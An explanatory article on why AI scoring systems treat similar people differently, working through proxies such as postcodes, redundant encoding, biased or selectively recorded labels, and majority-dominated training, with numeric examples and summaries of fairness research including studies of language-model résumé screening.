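# Why AI systems treat similar people differently: proxies, skewed training data and disparate impact

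## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Employers, lenders, courts and welfare agencies use AI systems to score people and help decide who gets an interview, a loan, bail or a benefit. When such a system disadvantages people along lines of race, sex, age or disability, this is usually called algorithmic discrimination. It can happen even when nobody intended it or gave the system those facts.

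Robin and Alex apply for the same call-centre job. Both have five years of experience, and both got 70 out of 100 on the employer's skills test. The employer's software gives Robin 78 points and Alex 58, and only people with 65 or more get an interview. Several things could have produced the gap. The software may use another fact that correlates with race, such as an address. The old records used to build the software's rules may undervalue people like Alex, or may contain too few of them for the rules to fit them well. The gap may even be partly luck, so that the same software, built a second time, would have given Alex an interview. These explanations call for different evidence and different repairs, and telling them apart requires knowing how the software produces a score.

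### From past cases to a score

Suppose the employer has records of 2,000 past and present staff. Each record holds some inputs, meaning facts known when the person applied: years of experience, test mark, and distance from home to work. It also holds a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Here the label is whether the person stayed at least a year. The employer wants good staff and uses staying a year as a stand-in for that.

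The model is a formula that turns inputs into a number. Fitting it means choosing how much each input counts. A computer tries a set of weights, compares the resulting scores with the labels, and shifts the weights so that people who stayed score higher than people who left. It repeats this until further changes bring little improvement. Say the result is:

score = 20 + (4 × years of experience) + (0.6 × test mark) − (0.8 × kilometres from work)

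Robin lives 5 kilometres away and gets 20 + 20 + 42 − 4 = 78. Alex lives 30 kilometres away and gets 20 + 20 + 42 − 24 = 58. The employer then sets a cutoff of 65, which turns scores into decisions.

All 20 points of the gap come from distance, though nobody wrote a rule against long commutes. The fitting procedure derived the weight of −0.8 from the records, because people who lived far away had tended to leave sooner. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes this as deferring the question of relevance to the data. The procedure has no information about why a pattern exists, so it treats patterns that reflect ability the same way as patterns that reflect past mistreatment. Larger models have millions of weights and no formula a person could read, but the steps are the same.

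A language model reaches its score differently. Its developer first adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word across a large body of general text (pretraining), then adjusts them again using examples and ratings of good answers (post-training). A recruiter pastes in a job description and some résumés and asks for a rating or a ranking. The process uses no labels from this employer, and no weight reflects who did well in this job. The résumé also usually includes a name, which a table of inputs can leave out. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models this way without adapting them, though business secrecy prevents a reliable count.

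If Alex loses out to Robin in a ranking by an unadapted language model, the employer's own biased records cannot be the reason. The cause must be the general text, post-training, the wording of the request or chance. The general text alone seems to be an incomplete explanation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen language models on applications with different racial signals and found that the direction of the gap changed between model generations. It reports that OpenAI's models favored white applicants in 2023, favored Black applicants by a smaller margin in 2024 and showed no gap in 2026. Prejudice in old text is unlikely to reverse in a year, so developers' choices probably play a part.

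### Traits, proxies and rates

A protected trait is a characteristic that the law restricts as a basis for decisions, such as race, sex, age or disability. An employer who turns Alex down for being over sixty has based the decision on age, a protected trait.

A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected trait. A postcode does so wherever people of different races live in different districts. Less obvious inputs can too. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, cites research that predicted Facebook users' sexual orientation from their lists of friends. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes two uses of the word "proxy" that people easily confuse. An input may be able to stand in for a trait, or a model may actually use it that way. Distance from work might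 allow a fair guess at a person's race even if the model uses it only for information about commuting. Showing that an input could stand in for race is much easier than showing that a model uses it that way.

A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. If 80 of 100 native-born employees stayed a year and 60 of 100 immigrant employees did, the base rates are 80 and 60 percent. A selection rate is the share of a group that is selected. If the software invites 50 of 100 native-born applicants and 30 of 100 immigrant applicants, the selection rates are 50 and 30 percent. A model that predicts its label well will often turn a gap in base rates into a gap in selection rates. How informative a base rate is depends on the label. If immigrant staff left sooner because their managers treated them badly, 60 percent would be the correct share who stayed but a poor estimate of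 the share who would stay under a decent manager.

In law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, for instance by taking ten points off every woman's score. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the trait. The distance rule would be an example if segregated housing put most Black applicants far from the call centre, although American law lets an employer defend such a rule as a business necessity. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that removing disparate impact can introduce disparate treatment, because a designer can equalise outcomes between groups by purposely treating them differently, say with a lower cutoff for one group.

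### Three meanings of "similar"

Almost everyone accepts that similar people should get similar treatment. But "similar" has at least three meanings in this field, and a system that passes the test for one can fail another.

In the narrowest sense, two applicants are similar if their recorded inputs match. A fixed formula gives matching inputs the same score, so Robin and Alex would tie if the employer deleted the distance column. Anyone with access to the system can check for similar treatment in this sense by entering matching records and comparing the results. Near matches are harder to judge, since a cutoff of 65 separates an applicant with 65.1 points from one with 64.9. Comparing results also does not test whether the inputs describe people well.

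On a more demanding reading, two people are similar only if they are alike in true merit. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) presents a mathematical framework that separates the "construct space", which contains the qualities a decision should rest on, from the "observed space", which contains what was measured. In hiring, an applicant's knowledge of the job is in the construct space, and years of experience at a similar job are in the observed space. Someone who learned the work through unrecorded employment in a family business may know as much as Robin but have only two years of experience on paper. A model will score that person lower, and testing it on the recorded inputs will not reveal the mistake.

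Evidence for this sense of "similar" has to come from outside the inputs, either from a better test of skill or from the later performance of people whom the employer hired without regard to the score. Without such evidence, people rely on assumptions, two of which Friedler and colleagues describe. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are close to the truth. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar ability for the task, so a recorded gap between them reflects distorted measurement. Two analysts who start from different assumptions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model from the same data, even if neither makes a calculation error.

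The last meaning compares Alex with a hypothetical person who is identical except for a protected trait. For example, would the employer have rejected Alex if Alex were of another race? Researchers approximate this comparison with a paired-application test, in which they submit applications that match in substance but differ in a signal of identity, usually the name. A consistent difference in outcomes across many pairs is strong evidence that the signal itself affected the decisions. But changing the name doesn't change the postcode, college or employment history, and in a segregated society a person of another race might well have had different ones. A model that never receives names would pass a test that changes only the name, but could still put most of one group below the cutoff by scoring applicants on their distance from work.

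Castleman and colleagues held merit fixed while varying identity by creating the résumés themselves. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to produce a base résumé that met each job's stated requirements. They then made a reworded copy with the same qualifications and added signals of race and sex, such as names or professional awards, to the two versions. Two candidates count as equally qualified if they have identical job-relevant attributes. A sound screener should decline to choose between them or, if it must choose, pick each group about half the time. A 60–40 split over hundreds of pairs is therefore strong evidence of unequal treatment, though a single choice proves nothing. The nine models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, did not reliably decline, and in some occupations a few of them picked Black and women candidates more often. The design makes the candidates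 equal in merit by construction, but real applicants seldom come in pairs whose relevant qualities anyone can list in full.

### Where the difference can enter

The usual classification of the causes goes back to *Big Data's Disparate Impact* by Barocas and Selbst (2014), published in final form in the California Law Review in 2016. They argue that data mining, the automated search for useful patterns in large sets of records, can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius organizes their points into six ways this can happen, and most later classifications are similar.

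The earliest route is the choice of target. "Good employee" has no natural definition, so somebody has to choose one, such as selling the most, staying the longest or never being late. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses the example of lateness. If immigrants are on average poorer and live further out, trains and traffic will make them late more often, and a model built to predict punctuality will score them lower even if they outperform colleagues in everything else. The choice is often less deliberate than this example suggests. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of working data scientists, examines how they connect the data they already have to a broader aim, rather than first defining a good employee and then collecting data to measure that.

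A program can also pick up bias from its labels, the past decisions it is trained to reproduce. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort its applications, using its own earlier admission decisions as examples. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. An employer who had always rejected graduates of women's colleges would likewise get a program that disadvantaged women if it used its past hiring decisions as examples.

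Data collection can skew a dataset even when every label is accurate. Boston used a phone app called Street Bump to detect potholes from the movements of drivers' phones. Districts with fewer smartphones sent fewer reports, so their roads could look better than they were. The city set out to correct this distortion. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes a hypothetical firm with a handful of successful older employees whose backgrounds differ from those of the younger majority. A model fitted to that firm's records would mostly learn which traits go with success among younger employees.

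Features, meaning a model's inputs, can do harm if they are too coarse. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which is weak evidence of particular skills. If few members of a group attend famous universities, its able members become hard to distinguish from everyone else. More detailed information would help, but unlike the university's name, it costs money.

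Proxies pose the opposite problem, because the input predicts the outcome well. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that distance from home to workplace was one of its best predictors. It dropped the input because of the likely link with race, while other firms kept it. Barocas and Selbst distinguish between models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". Better data can fix a model that misjudges a group, but it will not fix one that correctly predicts an unequally distributed outcome, and it may widen the gap.

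The remaining route is masking, in which someone who wants to discriminate looks for an innocent-looking input that lets them do it. This is a hidden form of disparate treatment. The American retailer Target reportedly estimated from purchases of about 25 products whether a customer was pregnant, and used the estimate for advertising; an employer could use a similar score to discriminate. Barocas and Selbst thought masking was the lesser worry because discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from hiding it so elaborately.

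The routes overlap in practice. Alex's 30 kilometres could be a problem of proxies and, if leaving early is a poor measure of a good employee, also one of target. The classification also assumes that an organisation fits a model to its own records. But with a general-purpose language model, the developer has made most of these choices long before any employer writes a prompt.

It leaves out chance. Building a model usually involves random steps, such as choosing which records go into the training set, setting the weights' initial values and ordering the examples. Suppose the employer rebuilds the formula with a different random draw from the same 2,000 records, and its starting value is now 17 instead of 20 and its weight on distance −0.4 instead of −0.8. Robin now scores 77 and Alex 67, and both get interviews. The two formulas may be equally accurate overall. Researchers use the term predictive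 multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. A language model adds more randomness, because it commonly picks its words partly at random and can rate the same résumé differently on two occasions.

This kind of chance can affect results even when the records contain no prejudice and the inputs include no proxy. It can also affect some groups more than others. An estimate based on fewer cases varies more from one sample to the next, so if the records contain 1,900 people like Robin and 100 like Alex, the formula's result for Alex is likely to be less stable.

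## Theory: how a model recovers a trait it was never given

Alex scored 20 points lower than Robin on distance from work. We can't tell from the formula alone whether that weight reflects only commuting or also race. A smaller example with round numbers shows how a model can pick up a trait it was never given, and what an outsider would need to know to notice.

### Two postcodes

A town has records of 1,000 past job applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Half of each group is qualified. The town has two postcodes, North and South. Among both qualified and unqualified applicants, 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B live in the North. Local employers hired 80 percent of the qualified As, 40 percent of the qualified Bs and nobody who was unqualified. They ignored addresses.

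A model now learns from these records. Its inputs are qualification and postcode, its label is whether the person got the job, and it has no column for the group. The best score it can give is an average: among people with the same inputs, the share who got the job. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, calls this ideal score "a statistical lookup table" and explains that no other score built on the same inputs has a smaller average squared error. For qualified applicants the table looks like this:

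| | Qualified As (hired) | Qualified Bs (hired) | All qualified (hired) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 (160) | 50 (20) | 250 (180) | 0.72 |
| South | 50 (40) | 200 (80) | 250 (120) | 0.48 |

Northerners score higher because four in five of them are As, so their average hiring rate is closer to the rate for As. The model has reproduced part of the employers' preference without any information about who belongs to which group.

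It has also shifted the preference from groups to addresses. A qualified B in the North scores 0.72, although employers hired only 40 percent of qualified Bs. A qualified A in the South scores 0.48, although employers hired 80 percent of qualified As. How many people in each group then get a job depends on the cutoff score.

If employers had hired 60 percent of the qualified people in both groups, 150 of the 250 in each postcode would have got a job and both scores would be 0.60. Postcode would still correctly predict a person's group four times out of five, but it would not help predict hiring, so the model would give it no weight. In this example, the proxy does harm only because the records are skewed. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report experiments consistent with this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They added defects to the training data of seven standard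 datasets and found that proxies combined with biased labels could be far more harmful than having too few members of a group.

Accurate records can also produce the same two scores. Suppose the employers hired every qualified applicant and the label is whether the person stayed a year. If 80 percent of the As and 40 percent of the Bs stayed, the table has the same numbers, with "stayed" in place of "hired". The model gives postcode the same weight as before, but no label is wrong, so cleaning the records would not help. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone, because they differ in how the labels came about.

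### Why deleting columns fails

The obvious precaution is to withhold the protected trait, which is called blindness or "fairness through unawareness". If the model in the first version of the example were given the group, it would score every qualified A at 0.80 and every qualified B at 0.40, and it would give no weight to the postcode. Deleting the group column moves the weight to the postcode. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. When a model lacks an input that predicts the label, other inputs that correlate with the missing one take over part of its effect.

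Deleting the group label narrows the gap between the average scores of qualified As and Bs from 0.40 to about 0.14, because a postcode is an imperfect guide to the group. But each further input can restore some of the deleted information. Suppose the records also name each applicant's secondary school, and 80 percent of As but only 20 percent of Bs went to Hill School, whichever part of town they live in. A qualified Northerner from Hill School now scores 0.78 and a qualified Southerner from another school scores 0.42, which are close to the scores from a model that is given the group.

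*Classification* uses the term "redundant encoding" for cases where the other inputs together already contain the information in a trait. If a model used the trait and its builder removes that input and retrains the model, the new version uses the redundant encoding instead and computes essentially the same function.

The individual inputs can be much weaker than a postcode. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and ten yes-or-no features, each found in 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, and independent within each group. Guessing someone's group from one feature is right 60 percent of the time. Choosing the group that most of the ten features point to, with a coin toss for ties, is right about 73 percent of the time, and with fifty features this rises to about 92 percent. Real features overlap, so fifty of them usually carry less information than fifty independent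 ones, but a browsing history can contain thousands. The textbook's example is visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the textbook was written. It also describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from people's DNA. The prediction would beat guesswork because DNA reveals ancestry and ancestry correlates with income in some countries, and removing a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

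The same arithmetic shows why deleting one proxy often fails. With one of the ten features gone, the remaining nine still identify the group 73 percent of the time, because a tenth vote can turn a majority among nine into a tie but can never overturn it. In the town, deleting the postcode works if qualification is the only other input, because every qualified applicant then scores 0.60. If the school column is also there, Hill School graduates score 0.72 and everyone else 0.48, so the deletion changes only who benefits.

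In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) discuss the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars employers and health insurers from using genetic test results or obvious substitutes such as family medical history. They think this may stop a person trying to get around the ban, but argue that a model with enough data would use less obvious substitutes, such as membership of a genetics group on social media or some combination of location, browsing and shopping records. They consider this inevitable whenever a forbidden trait predicts the outcome in a way that no permitted data captures more directly.

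"Inevitable" is too strong for small models. *Classification* points out that researchers sometimes choose a few inputs that are meant to be roughly independent of each other, and such a set may contain no good substitute for the trait. Prince and Schwarcz's prediction is about firms that use all the data they can buy, and the arithmetic supports it for those firms.

It is also hard to verify that a trait has been removed. Many systems start from an embedding, a long list of numbers in which a pretrained model summarises a customer or a document. An auditor can train a second model to guess the trait from those numbers, and if it succeeds, the information is still there. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) explains that a failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because a different model might find a relationship that the auditor's model missed. If nobody has recorded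 the trait, the auditor cannot measure how well any model recovers it.

### What counts as proxy discrimination

Almost everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but people define it in different ways. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Michael Carl Tschantz of the International Computer Science Institute collects definitions from earlier work and breaks them into seven elements. Each element can be tested on the town.

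The test is more informative in another version of the story, where employers ignored the group but preferred Northerners, perhaps because the night bus does not run to the South. They hired 72 percent of qualified Northerners and 48 percent of qualified Southerners, As and Bs alike. A model trained on those records gives exactly the same scores as the model trained on the records of employers who favoured As.

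| Element | Question about the town | Employers favoured As | Equal hiring | Employers favoured the North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Does postcode allow a good guess at the group? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy use | Does changing only the postcode change the score? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Target unused | Does the model run without the group? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact | Do the groups' average scores differ? | Yes | No | Yes |
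| Consequential use | Does using the postcode cause that difference? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capacity-induced use | Does the model use postcode because it reveals the group? | Yes | No | No |
| Substitution | Does withholding the group make the model use postcode? | Yes | No | No |

Some writers call any input with capacity a proxy. By that standard the postcode is a proxy in all three versions, even the one where it affects nobody. Tschantz objects that capacity is too easy to find. A test for the sickle-cell gene correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using a proxy for race. Capacity also depends on the population. A correlation could be strong in Atlanta, absent in Georgia as a whole and strong across the United States, and a firm that sells hiring software worldwide would have no obvious population in which to measure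 it.

Definitions that require both capacity and use rule out the equal-hiring version, but only the last two elements, substitution and capacity-induced use, rule out the version in which employers favoured the North. To test for substitution, an auditor retrains the model with the group column included. If employers favoured As, the postcode's weight disappears, because As score 0.80 and Bs 0.40 wherever they live. If employers favoured the North, the weight stays the same. To test for capacity-induced use, the auditor trains the model on data in which postcode and group are unrelated, for example with half of each group in each postcode. Both postcodes then score 0.60 if employers favoured As, but the scores are still 0.72 and 0.48 if they favoured the North.

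Prince and Schwarcz's definition belongs with these last two elements. They call a neutral-looking practice proxy discrimination only if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly for that reason. In their example, a life insurer's model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of those cancers, so membership helps predict claims by revealing genetic risk. The insurer is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic information. Black customers may pay more as a result, but membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

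By this definition, the model that results from employers favouring As is a case of proxy discrimination, while the one that results from employers favouring the North is ordinary disparate impact. Yet the two models are identical, so an auditor cannot tell which is which by inspecting them and needs past records that include group membership. This is a strong argument for letting firms collect data on protected traits, or even requiring them to, which is one of the remedies Prince and Schwarcz propose.

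The definition is less clear about skewed records. Prince and Schwarcz call a trait "directly predictive" if it predicts the outcome in correctly labelled and collected data, and no neutral data captures its effect more directly. When employers favoured As, group membership predicted who was hired but not who could do the job. Whether the postcode was "useful" therefore depends on whether the firm wants to copy old decisions or find capable people. The definition fits best where the records are accurate, as when 80 percent of As and 40 percent of Bs really stayed a year. The seven elements do not separate these cases either, because accurate records with different base rates get the same answer on every element as records from employers who favoured As. A finding of proxy discrimination therefore does not show whether the records were wrong.

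When a trait is predictive, the right remedy depends on why, and Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three possibilities. The trait may itself cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. It may stand in for a cause that is hard to measure. Young women have fewer car accidents than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers have had little direct data on care. Or the trait may stand in for something easily measured that the firm left out. For a job that needs tall people, for example, a model might use viewing habits to infer sex, and sex to infer height. More data makes proxies for a trait that causes the outcome more accurate, but it can make the other two kinds unnecessary. An insurer that records sudden braking has less reason to infer a driver's sex, and an employer can ask applicants their height instead of inferring it.

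The substitution test also has a technical weakness, because it assumes that a model will drop the proxy once it is given the trait. Some fitting methods instead spread weight over every input that helps. Tschantz cites ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights. If two inputs are identical, it gives each a weight of 0.5, and if one is missing, it gives the other a weight of 1. The test would then classify each as a proxy for the other, and deciding which one matters requires knowledge of the subject.

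*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) uses formal logic to define an input as a proxy only relative to a context and a stated body of background knowledge. If that knowledge does not mention the protected trait, the input is not a proxy. An auditor who had no information about where As and Bs live would therefore have to conclude that the postcode is not a proxy, whatever the employers had done.

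Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is right. The term covers a cluster of related concerns, and the case for using it gets stronger as more of its elements are present. He thinks research that tries to define proxy discrimination exactly and then eliminate it will either settle on an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification. The town example partly supports his view, since a ban on inputs with capacity would forbid a harmless postcode. But definitions based on why an input is useful separate cases that need different remedies, and an ordinary retraining test can tell those cases apart if somebody has recorded the trait.

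### Measuring and reducing proxy capacity

Lenders have to decide which inputs to keep before there is agreement on a definition. Many sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists, partly by judgement and partly by correlation. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a uniform test for capacity, the first element in the table, and a way to reduce it without deleting the input. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace, and discloses that the company funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has patent applications pending on some of them.

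The test looks for the most revealing value of an input, or the most revealing range of values. If any value concentrates members of a group strongly enough, the input counts as a proxy. Sharma measures strength by how much the value multiplies the odds of membership, a number called the Bayes factor. In the town as a whole the odds that someone is an A are 1 to 1, and in the North they are 4 to 1, so the Bayes factor is 4. For a group that makes up a share g of the population and a required Bayes factor k, the test flags an input if some value contains at least this share of members:

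threshold = k × g / (1 − g + k × g)

For the town, g is 0.5. If k is 3, the threshold is 0.75, and the test flags the postcode because 80 percent of Northerners are As. If k is 19, the threshold is 0.95, and the test does not flag it. The formula requires equally strong evidence for groups of different sizes. A flat rule that flagged a value only if it made membership 95 percent certain would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that is half the population and about 614 for a group that is 3 percent, so it would seldom protect small groups.

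Looking for an input's single most revealing value catches proxies that averages miss. In one test on 10,000 artificial records, Sharma concentrated a group in a narrow band in the middle of an input's range. The group's estimated share of records reached 78 percent in that band, against 20 percent overall, but the ordinary correlation between input and group was only 0.02. On the Adult dataset, a widely used extract of American census records, the same method flagged birth in the Philippines, China or Vietnam as revealing that someone was Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information, a common average measure, ranked birth in the United States above all of these, although only 1 percent of the American-born people in the data belonged to that group.

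The second step adjusts the flagged input. Sharma gives the example of the length of a borrower's credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender could cap it at some number of years, so that it no longer singles out the oldest borrowers but still separates new borrowers from established ones. The general method trains a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction for each person from the other inputs. Training favours corrections that lower the highest concentration of the group and penalises large corrections. Training requires data on everyone's group, but the trained adjuster runs without it.

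Sharma measures the loss of accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In artificial data with a strongly predictive proxy, deleting the input lowered AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. Adjusting the input instead avoided 68 to 90 percent of that loss, depending on the type of adjuster and the strength of the proxy, and the adjusted input always passed the test at a Bayes factor of 19.

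Sharma demonstrated the method on real data from a 2018 census survey of California, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Lack of a high-school diploma was a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race", with a Bayes factor of 3.2, just over Sharma's limit of 3 for this case. Deleting education lowered AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One middling setting of the adjuster cut the Bayes factor to about 1.5 and kept roughly three quarters of the AUC that deletion lost. Adding random noise to the education column until it revealed about as little eliminated that advantage over deletion. Adjustment therefore reduced accuracy slightly, for an input that was barely a proxy to begin with. Sharma did not test the method on a working lending system.

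The test's result depends heavily on the threshold k, which Sharma leaves to the firm. At k = 19, the value used in the artificial tests, education in California would have passed. Sharma suggests choosing k guided by the Bayes factors of inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. A threshold chosen that way would carry over any flaws in current practice. The test also doesn't use the label, so at k = 3 it would flag the town's postcode even under equal hiring, where the postcode does no harm.

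American lenders seldom know their applicants' race, and usually estimate it from surname and address. Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to allow for errors in these estimates, but the correction fails if the input being tested was also used to make the estimate. A lender therefore cannot use it to test postcodes, the best-known proxy, unless it has another source of data on race.

The test's biggest gap is that it checks one input at a time. Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can each pass and still reveal the group together, and leaves that problem to checks for disparate impact. A feature that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other have carries a Bayes factor of only 1.5. Fifty such features would each pass, even at the stricter of the two readings of the town's postcode, but together they would identify the group 92 percent of the time. A passage of text can likewise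 show the writer's dialect even when each word reveals little.

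## Theory: how skewed records become skewed decisions

The town's records were misleading because employers had favoured one group. Records can also be misleading when the people who kept them favoured nobody. Turning a model's scores into decisions can then widen a gap that was small in the data.

### Labels that measure something else

A firm wants to predict which employees make serious mistakes. It has 1,000 employees in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 200 people in each group make one. Supervisors watch group B more closely, so they catch 80 percent of those who make serious mistakes in group B but only 40 percent in group A. The firm's files therefore list 160 people from group B and 80 from group A.

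Suppose a model predicts those files without a single error. It flags the same 160 Bs and 80 As, and any test against the files puts its accuracy at 100 percent. Yet it misses 160 of the 400 people who made a mistake, 120 of them As, and it makes Bs look twice as risky as As when the risk is equal. If nobody is wrongly accused, the relation is:

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases recorded

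The firm can see only the recorded rate, which is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases caught. A recorded rate of 8 percent for group A could mean a true rate of 20 percent with 40 percent of cases caught, or a true rate of 10 percent with 80 percent caught. More files of the same kind will not show which is correct. The firm needs a measurement from outside those files, such as an audit that checks both groups equally often. A badly chosen target causes a related error, as when an American health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were.

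Researchers have studied this problem most closely in crime records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and census-based population data. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many recorded drug crimes as areas outside them, although the estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city. A national survey is a rough guide to one city, but its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

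Errors in labels can make a disadvantaged group look better as well as worse. Brantingham (2018), in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, distinguishes prejudice against suspects from prejudice against victims. A neighbourhood's recorded risk rises when an officer exaggerates a minority suspect's offence and falls when an officer talks a minority victim out of reporting a burglary. In the second case, the neighbourhood may get too little protection.

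Without an outside measurement, an analyst can at most look for warning signs. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) checks whether an area's pattern of reports resembles that of similar areas, and treats a mismatch as a reason to examine the records rather than as an estimate of missing crime. Uneven recording also affects a model's inputs. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) found that this unevenness typically widened disparities in real data, and that standard methods for handling missing data typically failed to correct it.

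### Records of accepted people only

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose borrowers in groups A and B would both repay 90 percent of the time, and the lender lends to any group with an estimated repayment rate of at least 80 percent. Of 1,000 past borrowers in group A, 900 repaid. Of ten past borrowers in group B, seven repaid. Ten borrowers with a 90 percent chance of repaying will produce seven or fewer repayments about 7 percent of the time, just by chance. The lender now estimates a repayment rate of 90 percent for group A and 70 percent for group B. It stops lending to group B and gets no new information about that group, so its estimate can stay wrong indefinitely.

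A lender that overestimates how often a group repays will correct its mistake as it lends. If Bs really repaid 70 percent of the time but a lucky start suggested 90, the lender would keep lending to them, see the defaults and lower its estimate. An estimate that is too low persists because the lender turns the group away and never sees the loans that would have been repaid. Large errors in either direction are most likely for groups with few past loans.

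*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) points to the same problem in hiring and in decisions about releasing people from jail. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a court never sees whether someone it kept in jail would have offended if released.

Selective records can also make a group look better than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants from one district have savings that a loan officer noticed but did not enter in the file. Those 20 each have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the other 80 have a 60 percent chance, for an average of 67 percent. If the officer accepted only the 20, the district's recorded repayment rate would be about 95 percent, and a model without information about savings would predict that rate for all 100.

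A normal accuracy check misses both errors because it uses only people whose outcome the lender knows. One remedy is to accept a few randomly chosen applicants whom the lender would otherwise reject. Fifty loans to Bs would produce about 45 repayments, enough to show that the estimate of 70 percent was probably wrong. If the estimate was right, about 15 of the 50 borrowers would default instead of five.

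### One rule for two groups

A model trained on accurate and complete records can still predict poorly for a small group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 job applicants are in a majority group and 100 are in a minority, and that half of each group would succeed in the job. In the majority, a long stay with a previous employer predicts success correctly 80 percent of the time. In the minority, a long stay predicts failure, perhaps because the best people in their trade move between short contracts.

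| Rule | Right about the majority | Right about the minority | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer long stays | 720 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 74% |
| Prefer short stays | 180 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 26% |
| Prefer long stays in the majority, short stays in the minority | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 80% |

The best single rule is right 74 percent of the time overall but 20 percent of the time for the minority, much worse than tossing a coin. Collecting a million records in the same proportions would produce the same rule. The third rule helps the minority without reducing accuracy for the majority. But a model can find it only if its inputs indicate each person's group, so deleting the protected trait and all its proxies would hurt the minority in this case.

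Training favours the majority because it usually minimises the average error over all examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, express this mathematically for software that marks school science answers. The overall average is the sum of each group's own average error, weighted by the group's share of the data. The same shares weight each group's influence on every adjustment that training makes to the model. High-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1 percent of their data, so a model could misjudge nearly all of them with little effect on its average error.

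Large models have enough weights to treat the same feature differently in different contexts, so they could in principle fit both the majority and the minority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens during training by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly shifts a model's weights in the direction that reduces its total error fastest. The paper splits that error into a majority part and a minority part, then compares the solutions for everyone's data with "stereotypical" solutions, which are those for the majority's data alone. A "solution" here is any setting of the weights where the slope of the error is zero, so gradient descent stops changing them.

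Their theorem pairs each solution for everyone with exactly one stereotypical solution, and shows that the distance between the two sets of weights is at most

4τ / δ

where τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's error, and δ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's error wherever its slope is small. A small minority contributes little to the total, so τ is small and the two solutions almost coincide. Bachoc and colleagues also show that, except in small regions around the stereotypical solutions, any step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error. The minority has no such guarantee there.

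The theorem requires that τ be small compared with δ, that the curvature of both errors change gradually, and that no solution lie near the edge of the region under study. The majority's error must also have no flat directions at its solutions, so that any slight change to the weights makes the error curve upward or downward. This last condition is hard for large networks to meet because they often have many more weights than they need. Bachoc and colleagues point out that a small penalty on large weights, a common practice, almost always removes flat directions. But a small penalty may also leave δ small, which can make the limit of 4τ/δ too large to be useful.

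They also calculate how long a model takes to catch up if it follows an "unlucky" path, reaching a stereotypical solution before moving on. Reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its starting value takes at least (1/Λ) × ln(1/ε) units of training time, where Λ is the highest curvature of the total error. In their one-variable example, Λ is close to 1, so covering 99 percent of the distance with a step size of 0.01 takes about 460 more steps. The proof does not show how often training follows such a path.

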